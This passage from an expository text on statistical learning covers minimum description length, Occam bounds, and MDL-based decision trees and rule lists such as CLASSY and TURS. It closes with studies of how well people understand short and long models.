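All these pruning methods first build a large tree and then discard much of it. Martin (1997), in *An Exact Probability Metric for Decision Tree Splitting and Stopping*, argues that this is usually unnecessary and that early stopping has performed poorly largely because of approximate statistical tests and arbitrary thresholds. Martin instead uses the hypergeometric distribution to calculate the exact probability that a split as good as the observed one would occur by chance. Trees stopped by this test were simpler than those pruned afterwards and typically no less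 accurate, so patterns like exclusive-or may be uncommon in the datasets researchers use for such comparisons. On the 64 inputs above, though, Martin's test would also stop before the middle cut, because both sides of it contain exactly the mixture of classes expected by chance.

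## What a shorter description guarantees and where it fails (1991–2019)

MDL codes reject many splits that work only by chance, but a code length does not measure how often the rules from an accepted split will be wrong on new inputs. Learning theory partly answers that question using only the length of the description and its errors on the sample.

### From code length to error rate

Suppose someone fixes a prefix code for rules before seeing any data, and let L(h) be the length in bits of the code for rule h. The n inputs in the sample come independently from the same source as future inputs. The observed error of h is the share of the sample it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new input wrong.

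For a single rule chosen in advance, the two are usually close. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the true error exceeds the observed error by more than a is at most

e^(−2na²).

A program that searches through many rules can't rely on this directly, because some rules will look better on the sample than they are. It can compensate by giving rules with longer codewords a wider margin. Let δ be the total risk of a wrong conclusion that the user will accept, and choose the margin a(h) so that Hoeffding's limit for rule h equals δ · 2^(−L(h)). Solving for the margin gives

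a(h) = √[(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

The probability that at least one rule exceeds its margin is no more than the sum of these limits, δ · Σ 2^(−L(h)). By the Kraft inequality, that sum is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the code satisfies

true error ≤ observed error + a(h),

including whichever rule the search selects. This is the Occam bound. With δ = 0.05, the margins are:

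| Length of the rule | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 18 bits | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 100 bits | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

L(h) is the length of the model's description alone, since the observed error already includes the exceptions. For the bound to hold, the code must also be independent of the sample, so the cut has to lie on a grid fixed beforehand. Identifying a cut as "the gap between the 16th and 17th inputs" would use the sample to describe the rule.

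With a grid of 32 positions, the clean split of the 32 inputs takes 12 bits, including 2 for the answers in the two halves. MDL accepts this split with 17 bits to spare, yet the margin is 0.42. A tighter bound holds for a rule with no observed mistakes, because a rule with true error q gets n inputs right with probability (1 − q)^n, which is at most e^(−qn). By the same argument, the true error is then at most (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, or 35% for the clean split, which is still a weak guarantee.

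Minimizing the bound and minimizing the description length can also lead to different choices. Suppose a 6-bit rule is wrong on 10 of 100 inputs and an 18-bit pair of rules is wrong on 4. Identifying the exceptions takes 44 bits for the single rule and 22 for the pair, so MDL selects the pair, which takes 40 bits in total compared with 50 for the single rule. The bound is lower for the single rule, at 0.29 compared with 0.32 for the pair. With 1,000 inputs and the same error rates, both criteria select the pair.

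For a surrogate, the black box's outputs replace the true labels, and the rest of the derivation stays the same. The "true error" becomes the probability that the surrogate and the black box disagree on a new query. If an 18-bit surrogate disagrees with the black box on 4% of 1,000 queries, then with 95% confidence its fidelity is at least 87%. For a local explanation, n is the number of queries that fall in the region, and L(h) has to include the bits that describe the region's boundaries if the program chose them after seeing the outputs.

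This figure applies only to the distribution that supplied the queries. If a program makes its queries by randomly altering one applicant's details, the bound limits disagreement on applicants altered this way, not on real applicants.

### Is it simplicity that helps?

The derivation of the bound does not assume that a rule is simple. It requires only a code that satisfies the Kraft inequality and was fixed in advance. A tree with 100 leaves may have an 18-bit codeword, and its margin at 1,000 inputs is then 0.09, the same as for any other 18-bit rule. The bound nevertheless resembles a proof of Occam's razor, the maxim to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. *Occam's Razor*, a chapter of a textbook by Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani, presents a related theorem as a formal justification of the maxim, "albeit in a restricted setting".

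A long program that fits every data point can have a strong guarantee if it had few competitors. Shalizi gives an extreme example in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), which numbers all possible classification rules and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m up to n, the number of data points. Most of these numbers are enormous, so the rules are very long programs, but there are only about n/ln n of them. The chance that any rule among them with a true error rate of q or more fits all n points is therefore at most about n(1 − q)^n / ln n, which is less than 1% for 1,000 points and q = 1%.

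In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, Herrmann proves a parallel theorem that, by the usual reasoning, would justify preferring complex hypotheses. Herrmann concludes that learning depends on restricting the set of hypotheses, whatever the restriction. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025), Keinath-Esmail and Louis object to this "Anti-Occam" algorithm but note that Herrmann's argument needs only some restriction unrelated to simplicity. Shalizi thinks the algorithm is well defined but, like the original Occam algorithms, depends on how one represents the hypotheses.

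Sterkenburg, in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), defends a more limited version of Occam's razor, in which simplicity is a property of a class of hypotheses instead of a single hypothesis. Simplicity is measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. On this view, a program that may split regions freely searches a richer class and needs more data, even if its final description is short.

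People prefer simple models because they are easier to understand and because they supposedly predict better. Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, tested the claim about prediction by making decision trees more complex without changing any of their answers on the training data. Webb's program looks for parts of a leaf's region that contain no training inputs and checks whether inputs elsewhere are evidence for a different class there.

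In Webb's illustration, the three inputs with A ≤ 5 are all positive, so C4.5 labels that whole side positive. None of them has B > 5, and the five inputs that do are all negative. Webb scores the evidence for a class as (P + 1)/(T + 2), where P of T inputs belong to it. The three inputs with A ≤ 5 give positive a score of 0.80, and the five with B > 5 give negative a score of 0.86. Webb's program therefore adds a cut and labels the empty corner, where A ≤ 5 and B > 5, negative.

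Webb split each of 13 datasets 100 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and applied the procedure to both pruned and unpruned trees. It typically increased the number of nodes by about 50%. Accuracy rose significantly in 15 of the 26 comparisons and fell significantly in two. On the Pima diabetes data, unpruned trees grew from 165 nodes to 239 and their accuracy rose from 70.2% to 71.3%. No gain exceeded 1.6 percentage points, but according to Occam's razor the larger trees should have been less accurate.

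MDL would reject all of these additions. A branch without training inputs takes bits to describe and saves none, because the sender has no labels to transmit there. Webb takes this as a reason to doubt the usual MDL priors, at least for maximizing accuracy. The result doesn't contradict the Occam bound, which is weaker for the larger tree but doesn't imply that the tree will do worse. Webb also accepts the first reason for preferring simple models, that they are easier to understand, communicate and use.

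Fixing the code in advance penalizes a program for every rule it might have considered, even if it examined only a few. Domingos, in *Beyond Occam's Razor*, instead estimates a rule's error from the search steps that led to it, so the same rule can have different expected errors depending on how a program found it. A rule's description length doesn't capture this difference unless the code also reflects the search. Two versions of Domingos's approach significantly improved a rule learner's accuracy.

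### When two-part codes find the truth

The Occam bound limits the error of whichever rule a program chooses. It doesn't show that choosing the shortest total description leads to the best rule. Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum Complexity Density Estimation*, proved a result of that kind for hypotheses that are probability distributions. If p is the true distribution, the quality of the best available compromise is

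R(n) = min over q of [L(q)/n + D(p‖q)],

where D(p‖q) is the average number of extra bits per observation when the sender uses a code for q on data from p. Barron and Cover call R(n) the index of resolvability. It is the two-part sum again, per observation and with the expected data cost instead of the actual one.

They showed that the distribution with the shortest two-part code approaches p, and that a suitable measure of its squared distance from p shrinks at least as fast as R(n). This rate requires giving the model's code length a weight slightly above 1. If p itself has an 18-bit codeword, R(n) is at most 18/n, or 0.018 bits at 1,000 observations. If p has k fitted numbers, R(n) is roughly (k/2) log₂ n / n, which falls a little more slowly than 1/n.

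These results require that some distribution under consideration is p or comes arbitrarily close to it. They also don't establish how much data is enough, and a region of a few hundred inputs is a modest sample. *False Oracles and SMML Estimators* (1996) credits Barron and Cover with proving consistency for a wide range of problems, but adds that little is known in general about how minimum message length behaves with modest samples.

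### A hundred intervals on a line

Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, studied such samples using a problem where they knew the right number of pieces. They divided the line from 0 to 1 into 100 equal intervals with alternating labels, drew n points at random and flipped each label with probability 0.2. For each number of pieces d, their program found the description with the fewest errors on the sample. They then compared three ways of choosing d.

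Their version of MDL minimizes H(e) + H(d/n), where e is the observed error and H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). The first term is the cost per label of identifying the errors, and the second is the cost per label of stating where the pieces divide. Guaranteed risk minimization (GRM), a method of Vladimir Vapnik's, adds a penalty to the observed error. Kearns and colleagues used a lighter version than Vapnik's, which minimizes

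e + (d/n) · (1 + √(1 + e·n/d)).

The third method, cross-validation, sets aside 10% of the points and chooses the d that makes the fewest mistakes on them.

MDL had the lowest true error for samples of up to almost 1,000 points. Between about 1,000 and 2,500, GRM was clearly better, and MDL stopped improving. Beyond that, MDL, GRM and cross-validation performed similarly. Cross-validation was never the best, but it stayed fairly close to whichever of the other two was ahead.

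With 500 points, GRM used about 40 pieces and MDL about 200. GRM approached 100 from below and reached it at about 1,500 points. For a long time, MDL instead chose the shortest description with no errors at all, which treats every flipped label as a piece of its own. Kearns and colleagues estimate that such a description needs about 0.32n + 36 pieces. Their formulas give these costs:

| Points | Cost with 100 pieces (bits per label) | Pieces needed to fit every label | Cost with that many pieces (bits per label) |
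|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.44 | 196 | 0.97 |
| 2,000 | 1.01 | 676 | 0.92 |
| 4,000 | 0.89 | 1,316 | 0.91 |

At 500 points, describing the labels with the correct number of pieces takes more bits than listing them raw at 1 bit each. The description that fits every label is slightly shorter than the raw list because 61% of neighbouring points have the same label. That regularity is real, but it doesn't show which labels are noise, so the pieces make poor predictions. With more noise, the problem persists in larger samples. When Kearns and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, MDL was still using too many pieces at 15,000 points.

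Quinlan and Rivest had the opposite problem, trees that were too small, and corrected it by giving exceptions more weight. Adjusting a weight does not solve the problem here. When Kearns and colleagues halved GRM's penalty, GRM did better on small samples but used too many pieces on larger ones. When they increased MDL's penalty for pieces, MDL used too few.

They also proved that this difficulty affects every method that uses only the observed error and the complexity. For any sample size, there are two problems for which every such method does badly on at least one. In the first, all the true labels are negative, so the best description has no cuts, but every extra cut fits more of the noise. In the second, the label depends on many features at once, as in a larger version of exclusive-or, and the observed error hardly falls until the description includes all of them. A method strict enough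 for the first problem stops too early on the second. Cross-validation succeeds on both because it measures errors on new points, but it trains on only 90% of the data, which matters if the last 10% would have made a large difference.

MDL did poorly in the middle range partly because of the code used. Kearns and colleagues call their rule "MDL-inspired" and acknowledge that another code might do better. In *Finding Cutpoints in Noisy Binary Sequences* (1999), Viswanathan, Wallace and colleagues identified an inefficiency in that code and repeated the comparison with a revised code and a minimum message length method. In *An Optimal Approach to Mining Boolean Functions from Noisy Data* (2003), Viswanathan and Wallace report that a minimum message length method did better than GRM, MDL and cross-validation across different noise levels. The experiment by Kearns and colleagues is therefore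 good evidence that MDL with a reasonable-looking code can cut a region into far too many pieces, but not that this will happen with every code.

### A worse classifier with a shorter code

In the interval experiment with 20% noise, MDL recovered once it had enough data. Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* constructs a problem in which MDL never recovers, however much data it has. Misspecification means that none of the models considered is the true source of the data.

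Their problem has one good classifier and infinitely many bad ones, each of which outputs the value of its own feature. Suppose the good classifier has a true error of 20% and the bad ones 30%. In one version of the construction, 60% of the examples are "hard" and the rest are "easy". All the bad classifiers are right on the easy examples, and each has an independent 50% chance of being right on each hard one. The good classifier is wrong on a random 20% of all examples.

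Among 1,000 examples, about 600 are hard. A given bad classifier gets all 600 right with probability 2^(−600), but the list of classifiers is infinite, so one of roughly the first 2^600 will make no mistakes. Naming that classifier takes about 600 bits, and there are no mistakes to encode. The good classifier is first on the list, so naming it takes almost no bits, but encoding its 200 mistakes takes about 1,000 · H(0.2) = 722 bits. MDL therefore chooses a classifier that is wrong 30% of the time over one that is wrong 20% of the time.

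More data doesn't help, because both totals grow in proportion. With 10,000 examples they are about 6,000 and 7,220 bits. In general, MDL can choose a classifier with any true error below H(μ)/2, where μ is the error of the best classifier. The gap between the two errors can be largest at μ = 0.2, where it comes close to 0.16. Bayesian prediction, which averages over the classifiers, fails on the same problem.

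The code for exceptions is efficient only if mistakes are equally likely on every input, but here the bad classifiers make mistakes only on hard examples. A surrogate's errors may also be uneven, clustering near the black box's boundaries, because the surrogate is simpler than the black box by design. However, the failure requires infinitely many candidates. If a program chooses among a fixed, finite set of descriptions, the mistakes of every bad one will become apparent with enough data.

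Grünwald and Langford prove that minimizing an Occam bound does lead to the best error rate in their setting. Under the bound derived above, the bad classifier makes no observed errors but has a margin of 0.46 because its description is 600 bits long. The good classifier has an observed error of 0.20 and a margin of about 0.04, so its bound is lower, at about 0.24.

A related remedy keeps the two-part code but gives the data cost less weight, minimizing

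L(h) + η · L(D given h)

for some η below 1. With η = 0.5, the good classifier scores 361 in the example with 1,000 examples, and the best of the bad ones scores about 410. The second figure is lower than 600 because a bad classifier with some mistakes now does better than one with none. Kearns and colleagues analyse a version in which the relative weight of the data cost shrinks as the sample grows, and show that this keeps the number of pieces under control. The disadvantage is that a small η delays useful splits too. A later method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data by checking how well each value predicts the next label from the earlier ones.

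### How far the verdict depends on the code

Even with full weight on the data, two sensible codes can lead to different decisions about a split. Splitting the 32 inputs into halves with 3 and 13 positives failed by 1.2 bits under a code that gave all 31 cuts the same length. With the same data and rules, a code that gives the median cut 1 bit, as the minimum message length tutorial does, shortens the description by 4 bits, so the split passes. With ten times as many inputs, the split saved 81 bits, so a 4-bit change in the code for cuts does not affect the decision.

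The precision of the numbers in a description is another such choice. Gao, Li and Vitanyi's *Applying MDL to learn best model granularity* reports that a model's performance depends critically on this precision, and that too much precision generally makes the model fit accidents in the data. The earlier trials of decision trees showed the same sensitivity when the description length added by each cut rose from 1 to 6 nats.

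Someone could exploit this freedom by trying several codes and reporting the one that gives the answer they prefer. This can be corrected for with the Occam bound if the user lists the codes before seeing the labels. With eight codes, stating which one was picked takes 3 more bits, which raises the margin for an 18-bit rule at 1,000 inputs only from 0.088 to 0.094. No such correction is available if the user invents the code after seeing the labels.

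Grünwald and Roos make the choice of code explicit through a "luckiness function", which takes the place of a prior. The user decides in advance which data should get an especially short code, without having to believe that such data are probable. For example, in Wallace's adjustable code for leaves, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 shortens the code for 16 identical labels by 2.6 bits but lengthens the code for an even mixture by 2.5 bits.

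Grünwald and Roos also bring cross-validation and Bayesian methods into one framework. The label-by-label code from the 32-input example shows the link to cross-validation, because it predicts each label before using it, much as cross-validation tests a rule on held-out points. But cross-validation in the interval experiment counted every mistake equally, whereas the code uses 6.6 bits for a wrong prediction made with 99% confidence and 1.3 bits for one made with 60% confidence.

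## Sharper codes for rule lists and rule sets (2007–2024)

A difference of a few bits can decide whether a region is split, and the designers of early rule learners often chose code lengths by intuition. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, make this criticism of C4.5 and of RIPPER, a rule learner that William Cohen published in 1995. Both programs prune with MDL-style codes whose lengths don't correspond properly to probabilities. The implied prior probabilities may add up to much less than one, in which case the code uses more bits than necessary for every rule. Galbrun (2022), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, notes that whoever designs the code for a model can penalize unwanted patterns by giving them long codewords. This is useful, but it invites accusations of "putting your fingers on the scale".

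Normalized maximum likelihood (NML), a one-part code, removes the part of this freedom that concerns fitted numbers, such as the share of positives in a region.

### The same excess for every string

Suppose a code gives the label string y the probability P(y). With hindsight, the sender could have used a code fitted to the class proportions in y itself. The regret is the number of extra bits compared with that ideal:

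regret(y) = −log₂ P(y) + log₂ P(y given the best fit to y)

NML is the choice of P that makes the worst regret as small as possible, which solves

min over P of max over y of regret(y).

Y. M. Shtarkov published the solution in 1987. It divides the best-fit probability of each string by the sum of these probabilities over all strings of n labels from k classes:

P(y) = P(y given the best fit to y) / R(n, k)

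R(n, k) = Σ P(z given the best fit to z), over all strings z

Two labels from two classes can form four strings. The two pure strings, with both labels positive or both negative, each have probability 1 under their best-fitting share of positives. The two mixed strings fit best with a share of one half, which gives each a probability of 1/4. The sum is 1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 2.5, so NML gives the pure strings probabilities of 0.4 each and the mixed strings 0.1 each. Every string then takes log₂ 2.5 = 1.32 bits more than under its best fit. No other code has a smaller worst case, because any other set of probabilities must give at least one string a lower probability than NML does, and that string then takes more than 1.32 extra bits. The code that states the count and then the string takes 1.58 extra bits for the pure strings and 0.58 for the mixed ones.

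For 16 labels, NML adds 2.51 bits whatever the labels are, whereas the count-then-string code adds 4.09 bits to a pure string and 1.7 to an even mixture. In the example with 32 inputs, NML shortens the code for the clean split from 18.1 bits to 15.0 and lengthens the code for the single piece from 35.2 to 36.0. NML therefore favors pure regions a little more, but the split into halves with 3 and 13 positives still fails, by 1.3 bits instead of 1.2.

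The sum R(n, k) was long an obstacle. Strings with the same counts have the same best-fit probability, but 100 labels from seven classes still leave 1.7 billion combinations of counts. In 2007 Petri Kontkanen and Petri Myllymäki published a fast method based on the recurrence

R(n, k + 2) = R(n, k + 1) + (n/k) · R(n, k),

with R(n, 1) = 1. For two labels and three classes, it gives 2.5 + 2 · 1 = 4.5. For large n, log₂ R(n, k) grows like half of log₂ n for each of the k − 1 free proportions, which is the half-log rule again, but now the constant is known.

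NML applies only to the labels inside a region. Someone still has to design the code for the boundaries.

### A rule list for a zoo

A rule list is a chain of "if" and "else if" statements, in which the first rule that an input satisfies determines the answer. Proença and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists*, present CLASSY, a program that builds such lists. Each rule gives a probability for every class instead of a single answer. On a dataset of 101 animals, with seven classes and 35 yes-or-no features, CLASSY found four rules and a default:

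| Rule | Animals it applies to | Labels, CLASSY's code (bits) | Labels, NML (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it has no backbone | 10 invertebrates, 8 bugs | 32.5 | 28.3 |
| Else if it does not breathe | 13 fish, 1 reptile | 19.0 | 14.8 |
| Else if it has feathers | 20 birds | 17.8 | 10.8 |
| Else if it gives no milk | 4 reptiles, 4 amphibians | 17.7 | 15.8 |
| Else | 41 mammals | 23.4 | 13.4 |
| Total | 101 | 110.4 | 83.0 |

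To describe the list, the sender first states the number of rules. This number has no obvious upper limit, so CLASSY uses Rissanen's universal code for integers, which gives the number i a length of

L_N(i) = 1.52 + log₂ i + log₂ log₂ i + …,

where the sum continues as long as the terms are positive. The number 1 takes 1.5 bits, 4 takes 4.5 and 100 takes 12.9. The constant 1.52 makes the lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality. For each rule, the sender states the number of conditions with the same code and then names each condition, which takes log₂ 35 = 5.1 bits. A rule with one condition therefore takes 6.6 bits, and the whole list takes 31.1.

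CLASSY encodes the class labels with Rissanen's label-by-label code from the 32-input example, extended to seven classes, so the first label under each rule has probability 1/7. This code is not NML, and the table shows that it takes many bits to encode pure groups when there are many classes. The complete message, including the list, takes 141.5 bits.

The search starts with the default rule alone, which takes 255.5 bits. At each step, CLASSY considers a large set of candidate rules, each with at most four conditions, and places the chosen one just above the default. This affects only the animals that the default covered, so the program just compares the old default with the new rule and what remains of the default. It stops when no candidate shortens the total.

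CLASSY chooses the candidate rule that saves the most bits per animal, rather than the most bits in total. A first rule that picks out the 41 mammals by their milk would save 68 bits, or 1.6 per animal. The rule about backbones saves only 41 bits, but it covers 18 animals, so it saves 2.3 bits per animal and CLASSY adds it first. Proença and van Leeuwen wanted to keep broad, moderately accurate rules from taking the top places in the list, where they are hard to correct later. Choosing by bits per example gave better predictions on 15 of their 17 datasets.

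### Shorter lists and better predictions

A rule list is itself the classifier, so the rule that explains a prediction also produced it. Unlike a surrogate's explanation, that rule can't disagree with the classifier, but how often its predictions are right remains uncertain.

The 17 datasets had between 150 and 48,842 examples and between 2 and 18 classes. Proença and van Leeuwen compared CLASSY with the decision-tree programs CART and C5.0 (the successor to C4.5), Bayesian rule lists, a version of RIPPER, and FURIA, which combines the predictions of several fuzzy rules. They also tested a support vector machine, an accurate method that gives no readable rules. They ran CLASSY with one fixed setting on every dataset and tuned the settings of the other methods.

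CLASSY was about as accurate as most of the tree and rule learners, but less accurate than FURIA and the support vector machine. It did better on the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Among the five tree and rule learners, CLASSY had the best average AUC rank on the eight datasets with more than two classes and was in the middle on the other nine.

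CLASSY's lists also had few conditions. On the Adult census dataset, CLASSY and C5.0 each produced about 50 rules, but CLASSY's contained 114 conditions in total and C5.0's contained 630. CLASSY's AUC was slightly higher, at 0.89 versus 0.87. Across the datasets, CLASSY used significantly fewer conditions than C5.0. Most other differences between the readable methods were not significant, partly because 17 datasets are too few to detect small ones.

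A short rule list can also be much less accurate than a long one. On 28,056 chess positions in 18 classes, CLASSY found 195 rules and classified 50% of the positions correctly. C5.0 classified 78% correctly but used almost 2,900 rules, which is too many for a person to read.

Proença and van Leeuwen also compared the compression of the training labels with AUC on new examples. The correlation was −0.92, so shorter messages relative to the default rule went with better predictions. They regard this as independent support for MDL, but the support is weaker than the correlation suggests because each point is a different dataset. Labels that depend strongly on the features are both easy to compress and easy to predict, so a strong correlation would appear even if MDL chose badly among the lists for each dataset.

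Proença and van Leeuwen ran a better test by varying the lists within each dataset. They changed how many candidate rules CLASSY could choose from, up to several hundred thousand. On 12 of the 17 datasets, the setting with the best compression also had the best AUC, and on most of the others the difference was under 2%. The main exception was Ionosphere, a set of 351 radar measurements, where the largest candidate set lowered AUC by 3% with almost no change in compression. On this small dataset, description length didn't distinguish well between a good list and a worse one.

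### Lists of unusual groups

A subgroup list is a related kind of list that describes only the groups that differ from the rest of the data. *Discovering outstanding subgroup lists for numeric targets using MDL* (2020) introduced an MDL version for numeric targets such as prices. *Robust subgroup discovery* (Proença, Grünwald and colleagues, 2021) extended it to class labels, which it encodes using NML.

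CLASSY fits its last rule, the default, to the examples that the other rules leave over, whereas the default in a subgroup list always uses the class proportions of the whole dataset. For the zoo, CLASSY can leave the 41 mammals to the default, which then predicts "mammal" with near certainty. In a subgroup list, the default would give "mammal" a probability of only 41%, its share of all the animals, so the 41 labels would take 53 bits. A subgroup for them takes 13 bits under NML, plus a few for its condition. Proença and colleagues' program, SSD++, therefore finds the same four groups as CLASSY and adds the mammals as a fifth.

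Proença and colleagues prove that the number of bits saved by a new subgroup is the logarithm of a Bayes factor minus a penalty for testing many hypotheses. The Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit a separate distribution for the subgroup than the overall one. The penalty comes from the code for the conditions. If a subgroup can have any one of 35 conditions, naming it takes 5.1 bits, so the evidence has to be 35 times as strong as for a single condition chosen in advance.

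Proença and colleagues report that SSD++ did better than earlier methods on 54 datasets in subgroup quality, generalization to new data and list length.

### Points that satisfy two rules

The meaning of a rule in a list depends on the rules before it. Sixty of the animals in the zoo data give no milk, but the rule "gives no milk" applies to only eight of them, because earlier rules already cover the others. An explanation of why CLASSY gives a newt equal probability of being a reptile or an amphibian must therefore add that the newt has a backbone, breathes and has no feathers. The rule's region is a box with several other boxes cut out of it, and the number of cuts increases as the list grows.

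When rules have no order, it is unclear what to predict for a case that satisfies two rules with different predictions. Yang and van Leeuwen give an example about flight delays. One rule gives a flight in winter snow a 0.72 probability of being late, and another gives an evening flight from a large hub a probability of 0.35. An evening flight from a large hub in winter snow satisfies both rules.

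Many methods settle such conflicts by following the more accurate rule. Yang and van Leeuwen object that this implicitly orders the rules again. The evening rule then means "0.35, unless a better rule also applies", but the printed rule omits that condition. Giving the overlap its own probability doesn't help either, because the overlap would become another region, often with very few points, that neither printed rule describes.

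For a flight that satisfies both rules, their method, TURS (truly unordered rule sets), predicts the share of late flights among those that satisfy either rule (the union of the two). Suppose the snow rule covers 100 flights, 72 of them late, and the evening rule covers 300, 105 of them late. If 50 flights satisfy both rules, 36 of them late, the union contains 350 flights, 141 of them late, and TURS predicts 40% for the overlap.

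A prediction of 40% seems poor for flights that were late 72% of the time. Encoding the 50 labels takes 57.6 bits at 40% and 42.8 at 72%, so the conflict between the rules adds about 15 bits. If the two rules had similar probabilities, the overlap would add almost nothing. Yang and van Leeuwen prove that overlapping rules increase the expected code length per point unless they agree completely. A program that minimizes the total code length will therefore tend to let rules overlap only where they agree, so either rule is a fair explanation by itself there.

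An earlier version, in Yang and van Leeuwen (2022), *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification*, treated nested rules as a special case. If all of one rule's points lay inside another's, the smaller rule applied. The 2024 version uses the union there as well. That union is just the larger region, so a small rule inside a larger one no longer changes any prediction. To describe an exception, the program has to find rules for the larger region that don't cover that spot.

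### What the rules cost, and when to narrow one

TURS (2024) has a tighter code for conditions than CLASSY. CLASSY's code has separate codewords for "A and B" and "B and A", which wastes 4.6 bits on a rule with four conditions. TURS instead encodes which m of the d features the rule uses, which takes log₂ C(d, m) bits, and then the cut for each one. The order of the rules doesn't matter in TURS either, so its code subtracts log₂ K! bits for a set of K rules, which saves 21.8 bits with ten rules.

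The 2022 version had no code for conditions at all. It minimized only the NML length of the labels, so a rule with six conditions took no more bits than a rule with one. The resulting rule sets were much larger:

| Dataset | Conditions, TURS 2022 | Conditions, TURS 2024 | Conditions, CLASSY | AUC, TURS 2024 | AUC, CLASSY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 55 | 6 | 5 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| Chess | 299 | 44 | 33 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
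| Tic-tac-toe | 86 | 38 | 29 | 0.961 | 0.978 |
| Waveform | 707 | 129 | 126 | 0.911 | 0.910 |
| Magic | 1,321 | 154 | 228 | 0.875 | 0.888 |

The search algorithm also changed between the versions, so the missing code may not explain the whole difference. Still, the figures suggest that NML gives little protection against needless boundaries if the boundaries add no bits.

The new algorithm includes a direct test of whether to divide a region. TURS builds a rule by adding conditions one at a time, and each condition separates the points that still satisfy the rule from those that no longer do. Most rule learners judge only the narrower rule and leave the other points for later. TURS accepts the condition only if

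L(whole region) > L(narrower rule) + L(points left out) + L(condition),

where the first three terms are NML lengths for labels. This is the test from the 32-input example with a better label code.

Yang and van Leeuwen measured the test's contribution on data generated from a known rule. Each of 100 datasets had 5,000 points and 50 yes-or-no features, but only the first feature affected the label, which was positive with probability 0.7 if the feature was present and 0.95 if it was absent. With the test, TURS found one rule with one condition every time. Without it, TURS found an average of 12.5 rules with 5.6 conditions each. The problem would not have been visible from predictive performance alone, because AUC was almost the same, at 0.724 with the test and 0.722 without. It was visible in the description length, which was 2,050 bits with the test and 2,191 without. TURS was minimizing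 this length in both cases, but without the test it saved bits quickly at first by choosing easy points and then had to describe the difficult ones that remained.

TURS had the highest AUC on 11 of 31 real datasets. CN2, an older learner of unordered rules, also had the highest on 11, but TURS was usually closer to the best method when it didn't win. When methods whose AUC was more than 0.1 lower are left out, TURS used the fewest conditions on 16 datasets. Its rules overlapped on 23 datasets. When Yang and van Leeuwen replaced the union with a randomly chosen rule from those that applied, AUC changed by less than 0.01, so the overlapping rules mostly agreed. They use the number of conditions as a proxy for how hard a model is to understand, but didn't test this on people.

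### Trees with a histogram in each leaf

The same codes work when the target is a number. In *Conditional Density Estimation with Histogram Trees* (2024), Yang and van Leeuwen build decision trees that predict a distribution, such as the range of medical costs for smokers of a certain age. Each leaf holds a histogram with bars of equal width. The bars act as classes, so the NML excess for a leaf with N points and h bars is log₂ R(N, h), and the excess for the tree is the sum over its leaves. For 200 points, five bars add 14.0 bits and ten bars add 27.1, so a leaf gets a more detailed histogram only if the detail shortens the encoding of the data by more bits than it adds.

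For a tree with K leaves and m numerical features, the model takes

L_N(K) + log₂ (number of tree shapes with K leaves)

+ for each question: log₂ m + L_N(d) + log₂ (C · 2^(d−1))

+ for each leaf: L_N(h) bits.

There are 14 shapes with five leaves, so stating the number of leaves and the shape takes 9.1 bits, almost the same as one bit for each of the nine nodes. The number d is the level of fineness of the cut. At the coarsest level, the candidate cuts are C evenly spaced quantiles of the feature, and each further level doubles their number. A cut at a coarse quantile therefore has a short code, and the program uses a finer cut only if the added precision saves bits. This replaces the fixed precision q that Mehta and colleagues had to choose by looking at error rates.

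The program starts with a single leaf and tries every split of every leaf, fitting new histograms each time. It makes the split that gives the shortest total description length and stops when no split shortens it, so it can still miss patterns like exclusive-or.

The trees gave the best predictions among seven readable methods on six of 14 datasets, and had the best average rank. Neural networks were generally more accurate. On most datasets, the trees had fewer leaves than those built by CART or by CADET, an earlier tree method for distributions. Yang and van Leeuwen also added up to 20 irrelevant features, some pure noise and some noisy copies of real ones. Their trees almost never split on these, whereas CART's and CADET's often did. They argue that a tree's explanations are trustworthy only if it passes this test, because readers will assume that every split matters. They also suggest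 fitting such trees to black-box models that predict distributions, for which they knew of no local surrogate method.

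## Tests with people of short and long explanations (2011–2026)

Yang and van Leeuwen judged how hard a rule set is to understand by counting its conditions, on the assumption that people find shorter descriptions easier. Other researchers have tested this assumption by measuring whether people can predict a model's answers, whether they find an explanation plausible, and whether they notice the model's mistakes. Shorter explanations usually make a model's answers easier to predict, but people don't reliably find them more plausible or catch more mistakes with them.

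### Working out the model's answer

Huysmans and colleagues tested decision tables, trees and rules on business students who had never used these formats in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). The students classified a case, checked whether a classifier agreed with a statement, and decided whether two classifiers were equivalent. They did best with tables in which each case matches exactly one row. With larger classifiers, they gave fewer correct answers, took longer and felt less confident. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim report in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) that the effect of size was weaker in parts of the study.

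The amount of a classifier that a person has to read may be a better measure than its total size. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people, some of them experts in data mining, 98 questions about decision trees with 3 to 11 leaves. People's performance depended most on the depth of the deepest leaf they needed to reach to answer a question, and less on the number of leaves or the depth of the whole tree.

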